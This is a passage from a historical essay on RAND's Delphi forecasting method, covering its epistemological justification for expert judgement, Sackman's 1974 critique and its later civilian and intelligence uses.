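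Helmer still favored contact between experts. In the same paper he wrote that interaction with other experts would improve an expert's performance "most significantly", and he recommended simulation games in which experts play decision-makers together. A player with a narrow specialty then has to think about the rest of the problem, and learns to see it as people with other training do. Helmer objected to using discussion to settle on a single answer. By this reasoning, panel members could meet to learn from one another and still give their estimates separately.

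The bombing study had no discussion group to compare with its questionnaires, so the case for questioning experts separately was based at first on what psychologists knew about committees. RAND ran its own comparisons later, with the mixed results already described.

In 1967 Dalkey listed three causes of convergence that were "clearly at work": social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information passing between panellists. He acknowledged that he could not tell how much each contributed. He also pointed out that although a group has at least as much information as any one of its members, it has at least as much misinformation too, which he thought advocates of groups usually overlook. He knew of no way to determine whether Delphi's feedback reduced the effect of the misinformation, or whether it made close to the best use of what the panel knew.

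Dalkey said he knew of no specific policy decision explicitly supported by Delphi, and concluded that nobody could directly compare its effectiveness with that of more traditional advice. He also found the procedures "often rather cumbersome".

### When an expert's judgement counts as evidence

Helmer and Rescher (1959) tried to explain in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* why anyone should accept a prediction that rests on judgement. They were arguing against a view of science that Helmer knew well, and that Carl Hempel and Helmer's former collaborator Paul Oppenheim had given its best-known statement in 1948. On this view, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a description of the circumstances, and to predict it is to make the same deduction beforehand. For example, an astronomer can deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the sun,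 moon and earth, whether to predict it or to explain it afterwards.

Helmer and Rescher accepted that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences, but denied it for the inexact ones. They counted engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. An experienced nurse, for example, may see that a patient is about to get worse without being able to deduce it from any law of physiology. The nurse's judgment would be a poor explanation of the patient's decline, but it may be a very good prediction. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, list this asymmetry between explanation and prediction among the main theses of Helmer's work on forecasting, together with the view that local, tacit and personal knowledge is crucial to foresight.

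If a prediction does not have to follow from laws, something else must support it. Helmer and Rescher argued that an expert's judgement can itself serve as evidence if the expert's record supports it. The expert is then a little like a barometer, which a sailor can rely on without knowing how it works if its past readings have been a good guide to storms. The record must be better than a novice could manage, since anyone who forecasts a dry day every day in a desert will nearly always be right.

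The 1951 study did not meet this condition. Its panellists qualified as experts by profession, and nobody could have had a record of estimating the effects of a nuclear campaign on American industry. They might have had records on parts of the question. An economist could have been right or wrong about wartime shortages, and a specialist in physical vulnerability could have compared earlier estimates with the damage that conventional bombs did in the Second World War. This was a good reason to break the question into component judgements, besides helping to locate disagreements. But someone would still have had to check those records and then argue that they carried over to atomic bombs.

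Helmer and Rescher set this standard eight years after the experiment, so it would be unfair to blame the experimenters for missing it. But the standard is hardest to meet where Delphi seems most useful, on questions so new or remote that nobody has answered many like them before.

Helmer saw part of this difficulty. "Select your experts wisely" was the first of three rules he gave in 1967 for dealing with experts, but he declined to explain how, and admitted that it was far from obvious what people mean, or should mean, when they call somebody an expert. Even with a good definition, the data to measure expertise might be hard to get. Helmer's defence was practical. Public policy depends on expectations about the future, and for social and political questions no theory supplies them. Officials can wait for such a theory, or they can use expert judgement as systematically as possible.

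That is a strong argument for asking experts, since someone will make the decision anyway. It is a much weaker argument for trusting their answer, and it does not show that Delphi is the right way to ask them.

As a substitute for records, Helmer asked experts to rate themselves. In November 1965 twenty members of the business faculty at the University of California, Los Angeles, forecast ten economic indices for the last quarter of that year and for the whole of 1966, and ranked their own competence on each index. For each of the twenty forecasts, Helmer took the median answer of those who had ranked themselves highest. This was more accurate than the whole panel's median in about two thirds of cases. Helmer thought this "quite promising", but RAND's other tests of self-ratings gave inconsistent results, and a self-rating can at most help to choose among people already on the panel.

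### Sackman's review

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from RAND. Barry Boehm, who was convinced that an evaluation was long overdue, initiated the project, and the Air Force paid for it. Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies for the resulting report, *Delphi Assessment*, and defended a draft in two "lively 'adversary' seminars" at RAND. He judged the method by the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies set for questionnaires and for experiments on people.

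Sackman concluded that Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice", and recommended that companies, institutions and government stop using it until experiments had established its principles and methods. He allowed that it might have some value as an informal exercise for exploring a problem.

Sackman called it "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable and invalid, because he had concentrated on method and had not surveyed all the applications. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting techniques, so even if all his criticisms were right, they would not show whether an official would do better with a committee.

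Sackman complained that Delphi's organisers had no systematic way of defining experts, so nobody could repeat the selection. He also said there was considerable evidence that expert and lay opinions were in many cases indistinguishable. Helmer had already conceded the first point. The second is more damaging, because an expert panel that does no better than laymen fails Helmer and Rescher's test even if its record looks good. RAND's accuracy experiments could not rebut this second point, since most participants were students answering questions outside their field. For the same reason, the experiments are limited as evidence against Delphi, because real specialists might have had more to tell one another.

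Sackman wanted Delphi to meet the standards of reliability a psychologist would expect of any serious questionnaire. Its designers should try out the questions beforehand, relate the panel to a defined population, and say how precise the results are. He also wanted an outside check on accuracy, and thought Delphi's estimates were "necessarily suspect" without one. The defence is stronger on these points, since RAND's experiments had tested both reliability and accuracy. But those experiments tested groups of students, and a company can't tell from them whether its own panel of fifteen engineers would give the same answer as another fifteen.

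The demand for a defined population is less persuasive, because a random sample of engineers would not help an organiser who needs the three people who understand a reactor valve.

Sackman's most serious charge was that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Panellists see where the majority stands, and only those outside the interquartile range have to justify their estimates. Helmer had described this pressure as a merit. He said that having to give reasons led people without strong convictions to move towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument kept their estimates and defended them. Dalkey added that the organisers did not aim for unanimity and expected some spread of opinion at the end.

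Dalkey later found that people who kept their answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, which gives Helmer's account some support. But the account assumes that people with stronger convictions know more, and the burden is still uneven, because a panellist who guesses near the median never has to give a reason, while a better-informed one outside the range can avoid the extra work by moving into it. Asking everyone for reasons would remove this particular incentive but give the panel more work.

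Sackman also thought organisers presented collected opinion as if it were systematic prediction. He asked whether it was misleading to show only the interquartile range, and whether readers should see how widely the experts had disagreed in the first round. Neither inventor believed agreement proved anything. Dalkey had said that uniform answers are not necessarily solid, and Helmer thought a panel that split into two camps could still clarify an issue by bringing out the reasoning on each side.

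Still, Helmer's main illustration shows how easily a reader could be misled. A panel estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ran as late as 2100. After four rounds the median had moved much earlier, to 1990, and the interquartile range had shrunk to 1985–2000. Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had caused the shift. No machine could do this by 2000, so the panel had moved its median in the wrong direction while becoming more confident.

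Some of Sackman's other criticisms fit later Delphi studies better than the first study. He objected to "snap judgments on complex issues", but the bombing panel had been interviewed and asked detailed questions about the parts of a single problem. He also listed low cost and convenience among Delphi's attractions, which is hard to reconcile with Dalkey's word "cumbersome". As the method spread, organisers seem to have kept the rounds and medians more faithfully than the detailed questioning.

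### Delphi outside the Air Force

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) made the Delphi method widely known by applying it to subjects such as population and automation, on which readers without military knowledge could have opinions. Their panel mostly estimated when things would happen, and many people came to think of Delphi as a forecasting technique.

By 1974 Sackman could cite hundreds of published studies and users in Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union. Some of the studies concerned human values or the quality of life, and he found the applications so varied that they were almost indistinguishable from questionnaires in general. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, thought the number of studies might already have reached 1,000. Their collection, for which Helmer wrote the foreword, includes work on drug-abuse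 policy, the steel industry and planning at Bell Canada.

Linstone and Turoff defined Delphi as a way of structuring a group's communication so that the group can deal with a complex problem. They required only "some degree of anonymity", and called the method more of an art than a science. This definition offers a way around Sackman's objections, because a method of communication can be useful without producing accurate forecasts. But an organiser who defends Delphi this way can't present the final median as a forecast that deserves special trust. Linstone's list of eight pitfalls in the book includes illusory expertise, sloppy execution and overselling.

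The method also returned to secret use. The CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971) applied it to the intentions of the Soviet government, whose planners the bombing panel had impersonated twenty years earlier. The agency did not release the 48-page report until 2010. Businesses keep their studies private too. McKiernan (2007) notes that client confidentiality leaves little transparent reporting, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether organisers analysed the opinions and passed them on without bias.
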